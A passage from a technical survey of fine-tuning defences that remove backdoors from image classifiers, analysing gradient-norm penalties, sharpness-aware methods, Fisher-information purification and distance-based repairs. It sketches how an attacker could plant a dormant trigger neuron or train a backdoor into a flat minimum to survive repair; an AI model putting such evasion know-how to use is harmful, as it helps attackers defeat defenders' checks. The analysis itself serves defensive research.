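Hu ≈ [∇L(θ + ru) − g] / r

with an error of order r. Putting this into the formula for ∇L_pen gives

∇L_pen ≈ g + (λ/r)[∇L(θ + ru) − g]

= (1 − α)∇L(θ) + α∇L(θ + r∇L/‖∇L‖), where α = λ/r

The penalised gradient is a weighted mixture of two ordinary gradients, one at the current weights and one a distance r uphill. Zhao and colleagues, like both repair papers, describe a further approximation that they say avoids another Hessian. The derivation doesn't need it, because the expansion above already uses the gradient at the shifted point.

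If r is too large, the neglected terms matter. If it is too small, the two gradients are almost equal and rounding errors dominate their difference, an instability that Karakida and colleagues saw in practice. They also show that the finite difference averages the curvature along the short segment from the current weights to the shifted ones. The result is exact for a quadratic loss, whose curvature is the same everywhere, but not for real networks, where they got better test accuracy from fairly large shifts than from the exact product. They penalised the squared norm, which is a close variant. The finite difference is therefore a slightly different method from the exact penalty, and it also takes less compute.

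Each training step in GN-FT and in the second stage of TSBD runs as follows.

1. Draw a mini-batch of clean examples and compute the gradient g₁ at the current weights θ.
2. Copy the network and shift the copy's weights to θ′ = θ + r g₁/‖g₁‖.
3. Compute the gradient g₂ at θ′ on the same mini-batch.
4. Combine the two: g = (1 − α)g₁ + αg₂.
5. Discard the copy and update the original weights: θ ← θ − ηg.

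Calculating two gradients roughly doubles the compute needed for each step, but fine-tuning is short. Lin and colleagues run 20 epochs, or about 200 steps.

Both repair papers set r = 0.05 and α = 0.7, so λ = 0.035. They took these values from Zhao and colleagues, who were tuning for accuracy on ordinary images and found the lowest test errors with r at 0.05 or 0.1 and α around 0.7 or 0.8. The resulting shift has a length of only 0.05 over the whole network, well below most of the weight norms that Zhu and colleagues plotted for single neurons.

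### The link to sharpness-aware minimisation

With α = 0, the algorithm is ordinary fine-tuning. With α = 1, the gradient at the current weights drops out and the update becomes

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ru)

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) minimises the highest loss within a distance r of the current weights θ. For a small shift ε, the loss is about L(θ) + ε·∇L(θ). This is highest when ε points along the gradient and has length r, which gives L(θ) + r‖∇L(θ)‖. To first order, then, SAM minimises the penalised loss with λ = r, or α = λ/r = 1. The usual repair setting of α = 0.7 makes the penalty 30% weaker than SAM's at the same r.

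Zhao and colleagues point out this link and argue that fixing λ at r is unnecessarily restrictive. On the WideResNet, test error was 3.53% with standard training, 2.78% with SAM and 2.52% with their best setting. Unlike plain SAM, FT-SAM scales the shift according to the size of each weight.

### An example with two weights

Take a network with only two weights, a and b, and the loss

L = ½(a² + 20b²)

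The curvatures are 1 and 20. At a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gradient (a, 20b) is (1, 2), and its length is √5, or about 2.236. The direction u is (0.447, 0.894). A shift of length 0.05 takes the weights to (1.022, 0.145), where the gradient is (1.022, 2.894). The combined gradient is

g = 0.3 × (1, 2) + 0.7 × (1.022, 2.894) ≈ (1.016, 2.626)

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, b moves 31% further and a less than 2% further.

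In this example, neither weight affects the slope for the other, so the formula for ∇L_pen simplifies. If weight i has curvature h_i, its entry in the penalised gradient is

g_i (1 + λh_i/‖g‖)

The extra movement, as a percentage, depends on the weight's curvature and the length of the whole gradient. The weight's own gradient affects it only through that length. Other starting points for the same loss confirm this:

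| Ordinary gradient (a, b) | Penalised gradient (a, b) | Extra movement of a | Extra movement of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1.016, 2.626) | 1.6% | 31% |
| (2, 1) | (2.031, 1.313) | 1.6% | 31% |
| (0.1, 0.2) | (0.116, 0.826) | 16% | 313% |

Even when a has the larger gradient, b gets the larger boost. If both gradients are ten times smaller, λHu stays the same size because it depends only on the gradient's direction, so the boost is ten times larger as a percentage of the gradient.

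### Whether the penalty targets backdoor neurons

Zhou and colleagues argue that the penalty suppresses backdoored and hybrid neurons because their gradients are large, and changes clean neurons less because their gradients are small. The formula supports only part of this. Neurons with small gradients do change less, but the same happens in ordinary fine-tuning, where every step is proportional to the gradient. The penalty adds extra movement along directions of high curvature. If backdoored neurons have large gradients but ordinary curvature, the penalty does not single them out.

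In a real network, the gradient for one weight also depends on the other weights. The extra push on weight j is λΣ_i H_ji u_i, so a weight can move because it interacts with others that have large gradients. The penalty also uses a single norm for the whole network, which a large gradient in one layer can dominate. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) presents a method that penalises only a few layers, chosen during training. The method is meant to save computation and improve generalisation, but a defender could use the same idea to concentrate on layers suspected of carrying a backdoor.

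The gradient norm can also fall without any change in what the network computes. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by a positive number c and dividing the next layer's weights by c leaves every output the same. However, the first layer's gradient becomes c times smaller and the next layer's gradient c times larger. If the two gradients initially have norms of 2 and 1, their joint norm is about 2.24. With c = √2, each has a norm of about 1.41 and the joint norm is 2. The penalty falls by 11%, while clean accuracy and ASR are unchanged. Training may not rescale the layers this way, but a lower gradient norm does not prove that the backdoor is weaker.

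### What happens at a minimum of the clean loss

The most serious limit arises when a network already fits the clean data, because any minimum θ* of the clean loss L is also a minimum of the penalised loss L_pen, whatever the value of λ. The gradient of L is zero at θ*, so L_pen(θ*) = L(θ*). At every nearby setting of the weights, L is at least as high and the penalty is at least zero, so L_pen is at least as high as at θ*.

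This holds whether or not the network has a backdoor. If a clean network and a backdoored one are both at minima with the same clean loss, their penalised losses are also equal, so no choice of λ gives the clean one a lower penalised loss.

The same reasoning weakens the link between the penalty and flat minima, since the gradient is zero at the bottom of both narrow and wide valleys. SAM's original objective distinguishes the two. Within a distance of 0.05 of a minimum, the loss rises by up to 0.025 if the curvature is 20, but by only up to 0.00125 if it is 1. The first-order approximation that turns SAM into a gradient penalty discards this difference.

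Experiments with ordinary networks confirm that a small gradient norm provides little information about a network. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks with α between 1.1 and 2. The gradient norms all fell to nearly zero, but the final test error rates differed. Karakida and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 without a penalty, and its gradient norm still became almost zero, whatever the learning rate.

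In practice, fine-tuning never reaches an exact minimum, because the network can always lower the cross-entropy slightly by becoming more confident, and because each step has a finite size. The term λHu does not shrink to zero near a minimum, since u always has length 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, it can move the weight b in the example by up to 0.007 per step, however close b already is to its best value. The weights therefore keep jittering along directions of high curvature. This jitter might disturb a backdoor that depends on those directions, but nothing in the penalised loss steers it towards doing so.

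Karakida and colleagues prove that a gradient penalty can affect which solution training reaches when several fit the data perfectly. The proof is for a diagonal linear network, a toy model simple enough to solve, in which the penalty favours solutions that rely on fewer inputs. The two leading terms in their formula depend on the model's error on the data, one over the whole of training and the other at its start. Both terms are zero if the model starts with a perfect fit.

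If real networks behave similarly, the penalty should have less influence in GN-FT than in TSBD. GN-FT starts from a network that already fits clean data well, whereas TSBD fine-tunes after zeroing some of the weights, which leaves errors to correct, and the penalty can affect how fine-tuning corrects them.

### What mini-batches change

Neither method computes the gradient over the full clean dataset. Each step uses a mini-batch, whose gradient g_B differs from the full gradient g by chance. For batches of B independently drawn examples,

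average of ‖g_B‖² = ‖g‖² + V/B

where V is the variance of the single-example gradients, added up over all the weights. At a minimum of the full clean loss, g is zero but V/B usually is not. The mini-batch penalty vanishes only if the gradient is zero on every batch.

Single-example gradients that cancel over the whole dataset need not cancel within one batch, so the penalty can have an effect that the full-batch argument leaves out. It then favours weights for which the clean examples give similar gradients. This might weaken hybrid neurons, if their large gradients on single recordings cancel over the dataset.

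The effect is probably modest, because with 256 examples per batch, the typical batch gradient at a minimum is about a sixteenth as long as the typical single-example gradient. The single-example gradients are also usually small, because the defender's images in the CIFAR-10 experiments come from the original training set.

A penalty on single-example gradients would match Zhou and colleagues' observation more closely. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) penalises the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which is the average squared length of the single-example gradients, so gradients that point in opposite directions cannot cancel. But this penalty still uses only clean data, so it misses dormant neurons just as the mini-batch penalty does.

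### Curvature of the clean loss and of the backdoor

The penalty can still work if the weights that carry the backdoor lie in directions where the clean loss is strongly curved, because the penalty moves the weights further in those directions. Karim and colleagues offer some evidence that the backdoor weights do lie there. They trained a clean PreAct-ResNet18 and versions with four different backdoors on CIFAR-10, tracking the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the highest curvature in any direction. After 100 epochs, this value was clearly higher in the backdoored networks. Karim and colleagues suggest that learning two tasks at once leads a network to a sharper minimum.

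They also give a theorem about how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the weights move. Suppose the rate is at most L_c on clean images and at most L_b on triggered ones. Under the theorem, L_b is larger than L_c, and the overall loss of a backdoored network has the larger bound, L_b.

Neither result is enough to justify the penalty. The loss in the theorem includes triggered images with their true labels, which a backdoored network gets wrong by design. A defender without the trigger cannot compute that loss, and the loss on clean images alone may be no more curved in a backdoored network than in a clean one. The crucial step in the proof, that L_b exceeds L_c, rests on an informal argument that a small change to a few sensitive weights would make the network ignore the trigger. This assumes the backdoor is fragile, which is close to what needs to be proved. Even if the curvature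 is high somewhere in the network, it may not come from the backdoor weights.

How much a repair damages the backdoor depends on a second curvature, that of the backdoor loss, which is low while triggered images still receive the attacker's label. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, assume that the backdoored weights are at a minimum of this loss. If fine-tuning moves the weights by d, the backdoor loss then rises by about

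½ dᵀH_bd d

where H_bd is the Hessian of the backdoor loss. The penalty chooses d using the Hessian of the clean loss, so its success depends on how far the two agree.

In the two-weight example, the penalty moves b 31% further in one step than ordinary fine-tuning does. If the backdoor depends only on b, the backdoor loss therefore rises by 72% more (1.313² is 1.72). If the backdoor depends only on a, the gain is about 3%. If it depends on a third weight that does not affect the clean loss, neither method weakens it.

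### The path of training

Fine-tuning can also break a backdoor if it moves the weights far enough from their original values. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned networks with four different backdoors and measured the clean and backdoor losses along the straight line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. They used all the available clean data, so a shortage of images cannot explain the results. The clean loss fell steadily along the line, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every backdoor except BadNets, so in those cases the fine-tuned network was still good at both tasks. When they continued along the line beyond the fine-tuned weights, the backdoor loss rose sharply and ASR fell, with little increase in the clean loss.

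This may be because doubling d in their formula quadruples the predicted rise in backdoor loss. However, the formula applies only to small movements, and it predicts no rise in directions where the backdoor loss is flat.

The learning rate affects how far fine-tuning moves the weights. In 2022, *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* reported that it had a large effect on ordinary fine-tuning without a gradient penalty, and that raising it to 0.1 removed a backdoor almost at once. *TARE* (2026) describes a similar dependence in Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), a repair method that uses a fine-tuned copy of the network as a teacher. NAD failed in all 14 cases when the teacher's learning rate left the backdoor intact, but succeeded in 13 of the 14 once the teacher no longer had the backdoor.

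TSBD depends on the learning rate too. Lin and colleagues varied it in the second stage, and got these results on the Blended backdoor:

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74.79 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 (default) | 91.61 | 2.61 |
| 0.001 | 92.85 | 15.19 |
| 0.0001 | 92.88 | 29.33 |

The penalised loss has the same form in every row, so it cannot by itself explain the fall in attack success rate. How far the weights move in 20 epochs evidently matters a great deal.

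This complicates any comparison between the penalty and ordinary fine-tuning at the same learning rate. In the two-weight example, the penalised step is 26% longer in total than the ordinary one. Part of the penalty's benefit could come from larger steps, which a defender could get by raising the learning rate. A fairer test would match the distance the weights travel, or at least tune the learning rate separately for each method.

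### Whether any theorem links the penalty to ASR

No theorem appears to bound the attack success rate of a network repaired with this penalty. The nearest results concern other methods or much simpler models.

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough ordinary fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has only one minimum. The backdoored weights cannot be at the minimum of the clean loss, so gradient descent eventually moves away from them. Deep networks have many minima, so the theorem does not cover them. Where it does apply, the penalty is unnecessary because it does not move the minimum, which ordinary fine-tuning already reaches. Based on a corollary, the paper recommends a large initial learning rate to speed up the removal, which is consistent with the experiments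 on learning rates.

*Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) offers guarantees for I-BAU, a repair method that searches for input changes that act like triggers and trains the network to resist them. For linear classifiers, the paper bounds how well resistance learned on the defender's images carries over to new ones. This guarantee covers only triggers up to a chosen size. It is possible because the quantity that I-BAU minimises includes triggers, whereas the gradient-norm penalty includes only clean examples.

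Without further assumptions, the clean gradient norm cannot bound ASR. For example, an attacker could take a clean ReLU network and add a neuron whose pre-activation is well below zero on every clean input but positive on triggered inputs, where it forces the attacker's label. The clean outputs and clean loss do not change. The new neuron's weights have zero gradient and zero curvature on clean data, so the gradient norm does not change either. But ASR rises from almost 0% to almost 100%. A useful theorem would have to rule out such neurons, or show that changes elsewhere in the network during fine-tuning stop the trigger from activating them.

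## Other fine-tuning methods that single out backdoor weights

The gradient-norm penalty requires no assumption about where in a network the backdoor lies, and it does not directly affect neurons that are inactive on clean data. Most other repairs start from an assumption about the backdoor's location. Some target weights that change greatly during unlearning, large weights, or regions where the loss curves sharply. Others perturb the network to imitate a trigger, or move its weights away from those the attacker supplied. All of these methods need some way to protect clean accuracy, because hybrid neurons contribute to both the clean task and the backdoor.

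### Resetting the weights that unlearning moves

The first stage of TSBD relies on the finding that unlearning clean data and unlearning poisoned data change much the same neurons. Lin and colleagues use the usual 2,500 clean images and proceed as follows.

1. Copy the network and unlearn the clean images on the copy, at a learning rate of 0.0001, until clean accuracy falls to 10%.
2. Record how far each weight has moved, and add up the movements within each neuron to get its NWC.
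3. Rank the neurons by NWC and select the top 15%.
4. Pool all the weights of the selected neurons, and set the 70% that moved furthest to zero in the original network.

If the selected neurons are of average size, this resets about a tenth of the network's weights. The other 30% of the weights in those neurons keep their values, which preserves some of the neurons' contribution to processing clean images. Fine-tuning with the gradient-norm penalty then has to restore the rest of that contribution.

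Pooling the weights across neurons removes more of them from neurons with a stronger link to the backdoor. Suppose that one neuron's four weights moved by 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 during unlearning, and another's by 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Zeroing the half of each neuron's weights that moved most would spare the 0.7 and remove the 0.2. If the weights are pooled first, the half that moved most is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the first neuron loses three weights and the second loses one.

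Lin and colleagues compared the options on four attacks, zeroing more and more neurons until the ASR was at most 0.05%. At that point, before any fine-tuning, clean accuracy was 69.53–76.41% when they zeroed whole neurons, 64.20–78.64% when they zeroed 70% of each neuron, and 80.94–83.10% when they pooled the weights.

A defender cannot stop at a chosen ASR and has to fix the two percentages in advance, but this seems to matter little. On BadNets and Blended, Lin and colleagues varied the share of neurons from 1% to 90% and the share of weights from 40% to 80%, and the full method kept ASR low and accuracy high over a wide range. This also raises a doubt about the theory. If very different selections work about equally well, the exact NWC ranking may contribute less than the combination of erasing many weights and retraining. Zeroing the same number of weights at random would test this directly.

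### Shifting large weights

FT-SAM targets large weights, because Zhu and colleagues found that neurons with a high TAC tend to have large norms. It minimises the loss after the most damaging small shift ε of the weights θ:

min over θ of max over ε of L(θ + ε), where √(Σ_i (ε_i/θ_i)²) ≤ r

Plain SAM limits the length of the weight perturbation ε, whereas FT-SAM limits ε relative to the size of each weight, so large weights can move further.

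The inner maximum has a simple approximate solution. Write each shift as ε_i = |θ_i|v_i, so that the limit becomes ‖v‖ ≤ r. For a small shift, the loss rises by about Σ_i g_i|θ_i|v_i, where g_i is the gradient for weight i. This sum is largest when v points along the vector with entries |θ_i|g_i and has length r, which gives

ε_i = r θ_i² g_i / √(Σ_j θ_j² g_j²)

Each training step computes the gradient at the current weights, shifts them by ε, computes a second gradient at the shifted weights, and uses it to update the unshifted weights. As in plain SAM, the first gradient only determines the shift.

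For example, if two weights of 1 and 0.1 both have a gradient of 1, and r = 0.05, plain SAM shifts each by 0.035. FT-SAM shifts the larger one by 0.0498 and the smaller one by 0.0005, a hundred times less, because its shift scales with the square of the weight.

Zhu and colleagues set r to 2 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. Because r measures relative change, these values are less drastic than they look beside the gradient-norm penalty's 0.05. Spread evenly over 11 million weights, an r of 2 would alter each weight by only 0.06%.

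The relative limit also makes FT-SAM insensitive to the rescaling between layers that can lower a gradient norm without changing the network's outputs. If such a rescaling multiplies a layer's weights by c, the products θ_i g_i stay the same and each shift is also multiplied by c. The shifted network therefore gives the same outputs as it did before the rescaling, so the loss that FT-SAM minimises does not change.

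However, this objective does not explicitly penalise large weights. The shift is temporary, and the lasting change depends on the gradient at the shifted point. Zhu and colleagues observed that the norms of high-TAC neurons fell, but the formula does not guarantee this. FT-SAM also has no separate term to protect clean accuracy, so it relies on the clean images in the loss and a suitable choice of r.

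### Sharp minima and Fisher information

Two methods from one research group are based on the claim that backdoored networks converge to sharper minima than clean ones. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) introduced one of them, natural gradient fine-tuning (NGF), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*. They measured the highest curvature of the loss on clean training images, which was about 20 in a clean PreAct-ResNet18 and between 564 and 716 in networks with four different backdoors.

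NGF changes only the final layer, which turns 512 features into ten class scores and has 5,120 weights on CIFAR-10. In tests, ordinary gradient descent on this layer alone failed. After 100 epochs, the ASR of BadNets was still 98.27% and the highest curvature was still 556. After 2,500 epochs, the ASR had dropped to 7.13% for Blended but was still 82.34% for BadNets.

The natural gradient rescales each step by the Fisher information matrix F,

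F = average over clean examples of g gᵀ

θ ← θ − η F⁻¹ ∇L(θ)

where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct class for one example. Near a good fit, F is roughly the Hessian of the clean loss. Dividing by it shortens the step along steep directions and lengthens it along flat ones.

In the two-weight example, the gradient-norm penalty changes the gradient from (1, 2) to (1.016, 2.626), which shifts movement further toward the steep direction b. If F matched the two curvatures exactly, the natural gradient would instead be (1, 0.1), which puts most of the movement in the flat direction a. Because the two methods respond to high curvature in opposite ways, high curvature in backdoored networks cannot by itself justify either one.

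The update also requires inverting a matrix that may have no inverse. On CIFAR-10, Karim and colleagues use 500 images, 1% of the training set. A matrix averaged from 500 single-example gradients has a rank of at most 500, so a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix built this way cannot be inverted. Any working version needs a correction, such as a small constant added along the diagonal, and the size of that constant affects how far the weights move along the flat directions.

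To protect clean accuracy, NGF adds a regulariser to the loss:

(c/2) Σ_i F_ii (θ_i − θ̄_i)²

Here θ̄_i is the value of weight i before repair, c is a constant, and F_ii is the average squared gradient for that weight over the clean examples at the start of repair. The penalty for moving a weight is larger when F_ii is large, because the weight matters more to clean images, and is zero when F_ii is zero. In tests on seven attacks, adding the regulariser changed clean accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.2 points.

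The same group's second method, FIP (Fisher Information guided Purification), applies the idea to the whole network. Karim and colleagues would like to penalise the highest curvature of the loss directly. Because this is too expensive, they replace it with the trace of the Hessian, the sum of all its eigenvalues, and then replace that with the trace of F. The full loss is

L(θ) + a Tr(F) + (c/2) Σ_i F_ii (θ_i − θ̄_i)²

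where a is another constant. They justify the first replacement by saying that the largest eigenvalue can never exceed the sum. This is true only if the others do not add up to a negative number: with eigenvalues of 5 and −3, the sum is 2. The trace of F does bound the largest eigenvalue of F, which has no negative eigenvalues, but that bounds the curvature of the loss only as far as F resembles the Hessian.

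The two added terms may also work against each other. If backdoored and hybrid neurons have the largest single-example gradients, as Zhou and colleagues found in speech networks, they have large values of F_ii. The regulariser then holds in place the weights that the repair should change. Tr(F) reduces their gradients at the same time, so the outcome depends on the balance between a and c.

Fast FIP writes each layer's weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, where Σ is diagonal, and trains only the diagonal entries of Σ, called singular values. For a layer with 128 input channels, 256 output channels and 5 × 5 filters, this means training 256 values instead of 819,200. Karim and colleagues report that repair becomes almost five times faster. The method is less flexible, however, because it can strengthen or weaken existing combinations of weights but cannot create new ones.

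The comparisons with other defences in these two papers need caution. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the NGF paper reports an ASR of 2.84% and an accuracy of 85.96% for ANP, a pruning defence. The FIP paper reports the same two numbers for I-BAU, and it lists the NGF paper's I-BAU figures, 9.72% and 87.85%, under another defence, AWM. NGF and FIP also have the same ASR to two decimal places on nine of the 13 attacks that both papers test on this dataset, which would hardly ever happen in separate experiments, especially as the two methods train different weights with different losses.

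The NGF paper also reports that ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network cut the ASR of Blended to 4.77%, whereas it stayed above 80% in experiments by Lin and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues. This gap might be due to different training settings, but it makes the link between curvature and repair harder to assess.

Low curvature is not a sign that a network works well. After NGF removed the Trojan backdoor, the network's highest curvature was 2.74, compared with 20 for the clean network. Its clean accuracy, however, was 84.21%, compared with the clean network's 95.21%.

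### Perturbed inputs and perturbed neurons

I-BAU makes an assumption about the trigger instead of the weights. It treats a backdoor as a weakness to one small change δ that works on many images at once, and solves

min over θ of max over δ of the average of L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i), where ‖δ‖ ≤ C

The inner step searches for a single δ that makes the network misclassify as many clean images as possible. The outer step trains the network to give the correct labels y_i despite δ, and keeping these labels in the loss protects clean accuracy. Because the worst δ changes as the weights change, I-BAU estimates that dependence when it updates the weights. This estimate is the "implicit hypergradient" in the title of its paper.

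A BadNets patch fits this description well. WaNet and Input-aware fit it less well, because no single δ reproduces their triggers. The repair can still succeed if the δ it finds activates the same neurons as the real trigger.

BAN looks for the weakness in the neurons, which avoids having to guess the form of the trigger. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, so its output becomes

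φ((1 + δ) w·x + (1 + ξ) b)

They choose the δ and ξ of every neuron, within a fixed limit, to maximise the loss on clean images. The resulting errors spread over many classes in a clean network but tend to fall on the attacker's target class in a backdoored one, because the noise strengthens the backdoor, much as clean unlearning does.

For the repair, Xu and colleagues minimise

L(θ) + 0.5 L(θ with noise)

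so the network must classify clean images correctly both with and without the noise. They fine-tune for 25 epochs at a learning rate of 0.005, using 2,500 images on CIFAR-10 that played no part in training the network. This is a harder and more realistic test than reusing training images.

BAN and FT-SAM both make larger changes to larger weights. FT-SAM computes its shift in one step, separately for each weight, while BAN takes several steps and applies the same factor to all of a neuron's weights. BAN also starts its search from random noise. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on clean images but is close to its threshold, the noise might activate it, giving it a gradient that the search can use to strengthen it further. FT-SAM cannot shift such a neuron's own weights, because they have zero gradient.

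Xu and colleagues test a network for a backdoor before repairing it, to avoid reducing the accuracy of networks that have none. Using 500 CIFAR-10 images, they add the noise, suppress the features that clean classification depends on, and check whether the network's predictions concentrate on one class. The test gave no false positives on 60 clean networks with three different architectures.

### Moving away from the attacker's weights

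The methods so far try to identify something particular about the backdoor. Another approach changes the network as much as clean accuracy allows, without knowing which changes will affect the backdoor.

Distance-Driven Detoxification, which Wei and colleagues call D3, follows from their finding that ASR fell when they continued along the line from the original weights beyond the fine-tuned ones. Ideally, they would find the weights furthest from the starting point among all those with a clean loss below a set limit. In practice, they minimise

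−‖W − W₀‖ + λ max(0, L(θ) − 0.1)

where W holds the weights of the final linear layer, W₀ their original values, and λ is 10. Once the clean loss is below 0.1, which corresponds to about 90% confidence in the correct class, the second term vanishes and only the distance matters. Ordinary fine-tuning would continue to reduce the clean loss.

Wei and colleagues measure distance only in the linear layer, because moving every weight far from its original value could make the network overfit a small set of images. They also rescale W after each step to keep its norm fixed. Otherwise, fine-tuning could increase the distance just by doubling every weight in W, which would hardly affect the network's answers.

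FST (Feature Shift Tuning), which Min, Qin and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks different but relies on nearly the same quantity. It replaces the final layer with random weights and then minimises

L(θ) + α⟨W, W₀⟩

with the norm of W again fixed. The inner product ⟨W, W₀⟩ is large when the new weights point the same way as the old ones. If both have norm R, then

‖W − W₀‖² = 2R² − 2⟨W, W₀⟩

so a smaller inner product means a greater distance. As the final layer turns away from its old direction, the earlier layers have to produce different features to keep the clean images correct. The hope is that the trigger's features no longer lead to the target class. The main differences are that FST starts from a random final layer and never stops reducing the clean loss.

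The choice of λ in D3 involves a trade-off between accuracy and backdoor removal. With λ = 1, the network repaired after the Blended attack had an accuracy of 90.18% and an ASR of 0.13%. With λ = 40, accuracy rose to 92.78%, but ASR also rose, to 23.36%. A defender can measure only clean accuracy, and tuning λ on that would lead them to choose λ = 40, the worse repair.

D3 has looser data requirements. When the number of clean images was cut from 2,500 to 500, its ASR on BadNets rose from 0.74% to 2.31% and accuracy fell by about two points. Wei and colleagues also replaced the clean images with 2,500 artificial ones from an image generator trained to imitate CIFAR-10, and got an ASR of 1.11%. This would help a customer without access to the original data, if a good generator exists for the task.

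Wei and colleagues then considered an attacker who knows about the defence. They trained backdoored networks with SAM to place the backdoor in a wide, flat region that is hard to leave. The results at the strongest setting were as follows.

| Attack | ASR before repair (%) | After ordinary fine-tuning (%) | After FT-SAM (%) | After D3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.60 | 71.24 | 54.79 | 1.24 |
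| Blended | 99.78 | 82.17 | 91.93 | 2.74 |
| WaNet | 96.13 | 21.38 | 18.87 | 1.48 |

These results weaken the case for using sharpness to recognise or remove backdoors. An attacker can apparently train towards a flat minimum and still get an ASR above 95%. The test is less informative about D3 because the attacker only tried to make the region wider. A more direct attack on D3 would train the backdoor to survive large changes in the final layer.

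*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) also moves the network far from its starting point. It relies on the fact that reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections to the next layer, can change the weights a lot without changing any output. The method trains a curved path between the original network and a reordered version, keeping the clean loss low along the way, and takes the repaired network from that path. Both endpoints contain the whole backdoor, but the paper argues theoretically that between them the loss on poisoned examples rises while the clean loss stays bounded. The method does not need class labels, so defenders can use it on networks trained without them.

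### Finding the target class first

Two newer methods first work out which class the attacker chose, so the repair only has to stop the network from misclassifying inputs as that class.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) applies the idea to the features that enter the final layer. For each class k, it finds the smallest vector s that would make the network assign every clean image to that class:

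minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)·(x̂_i + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

x̂_i holds the features of image i, and w_k and w_j are the final-layer weights for two classes. The formula leaves out the layer's biases. With 2,500 images and ten classes, each k has 22,500 conditions. Only the hardest image for each competing class matters, so the conditions reduce to nine. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best s exactly, whereas I-BAU and BAN search for their perturbations by gradient steps and may miss the worst one.

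Backdoor training makes the target class easy to reach, so its s should be unusually short. The method converts the ten lengths to standard scores, which count standard deviations from the mean, and flags a class that scores below −2. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score in a clean network was −1.48, while the target classes of six attacks scored between −2.35 and −2.92. Fine-tuning then uses the s of the flagged class:

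L(θ) + β × (loss when s is added to the features, with the correct labels)

The network therefore learns to classify an image correctly even when its features shift in the direction that imitates the trigger. The first term maintains accuracy on clean images.

The rule never flags anything when there are five or fewer classes, because it requires a score below −2 and no standard score among n values can be below −√(n − 1). With many classes, low scores arise by chance. The clean network for Tiny ImageNet had a score of −2.45, and the paper uses a threshold of −3.5 there. The method also assumes one target class and a trigger that shifts the features only slightly. The paper argues that a trigger too faint to notice must have a small effect on the features, but a network can amplify a faint pattern.

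*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) uses class scores instead of features. Once an unlearning test has identified the target class c, the method computes a margin for each clean image x from the other classes,

m(x) = z_c(x) − (highest score among the other classes)

where z_c(x) is the score of class c before softmax. A negative margin means that the network does not choose class c. Fine-tuning penalises any margin above −3, using max(0, m(x) + 3). To protect clean accuracy, it adds ordinary cross-entropy and a second penalty that keeps the correct class ahead of its rivals. A later phase prunes and refines the network.

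A trigger that changes an image's features by v can raise its margin for class c by at most ‖w_c − w_b‖·‖v‖, where b is the strongest other class for that image. If every clean margin is lower than the negative of the largest possible rise, no triggered image can be classified as c.

This guarantee is conditional, because the defender cannot measure the feature change v without the trigger. The paper uses −3 because it worked in experiments. The threshold also depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose an image has a margin of −1 and the trigger raises it by 5. If fine-tuning tripled all the scores, the margin would become −3 and satisfy the rule, but the trigger would now raise it by 15. Protection depends on the size of the margin relative to the trigger's effect. In the paper's measurements, v became smaller and pointed less directly towards class c during fine-tuning, so the method did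 more than rescale the scores in those networks.

The same paper tests backdoors that stay inactive until someone compresses the network. In one ResNet18, the ASR was 0.40% as delivered and 99.96% after pruning 30% of its channels. When the network was repaired before pruning, the ASR was 0.91%. The repair itself, before any pruning, sharply reduced clean accuracy, from 90.93% to 84.65%. A low ASR at full size does not rule out a backdoor that appears after compression, which complicates the evaluation of all the methods here.

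### Assumptions, data and cost

| Method | Assumption about the backdoor | Clean images on CIFAR-10 | Work per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSBD, first stage | Its weights move most during clean unlearning | 2,500 | One gradient |
| FT-SAM | It uses large weights | 2,500 | Two gradients |
| NGF | It creates a sharp minimum, and changing the final layer is enough | 500 | Final-layer gradient and an approximate matrix inverse |
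| FIP | It creates a sharp minimum | 50 to 5,000 | Gradient of the loss and of Tr(F), which needs second derivatives |
| I-BAU | One small input change imitates the trigger | 2,500 in the comparisons | Search for δ, then a corrected gradient |
| BAN | Noise on the neurons activates it | 2,500 | Search for noise, then two gradients |
| FST | It depends on the old direction of the final layer | 2,500 in the comparisons | One gradient |
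| D3 | It weakens far from the original weights | 2,500 (also works with 500) | One gradient and a rescaling |
| Reconstructed TAC | A small feature change leads to a single target class | 2,500 | One gradient, with an extra pass through the final layer |
| Logit-Margin Repulsion | It has an identifiable target class | 500 | One gradient |

The work per step only roughly predicts the total time. On one graphics processor, Karim and colleagues timed ordinary fine-tuning of a CIFAR-10 network at 78.1 seconds, SAM at 116.3 seconds and NGF at 38.3 seconds. Applying NGF to all layers took 173.2 seconds. Logit-Margin Repulsion took 22.2 seconds on a newer processor. Even the slowest of these repairs takes only a few minutes at this scale, so running time matters mainly for much larger networks or for defenders who must try many settings.

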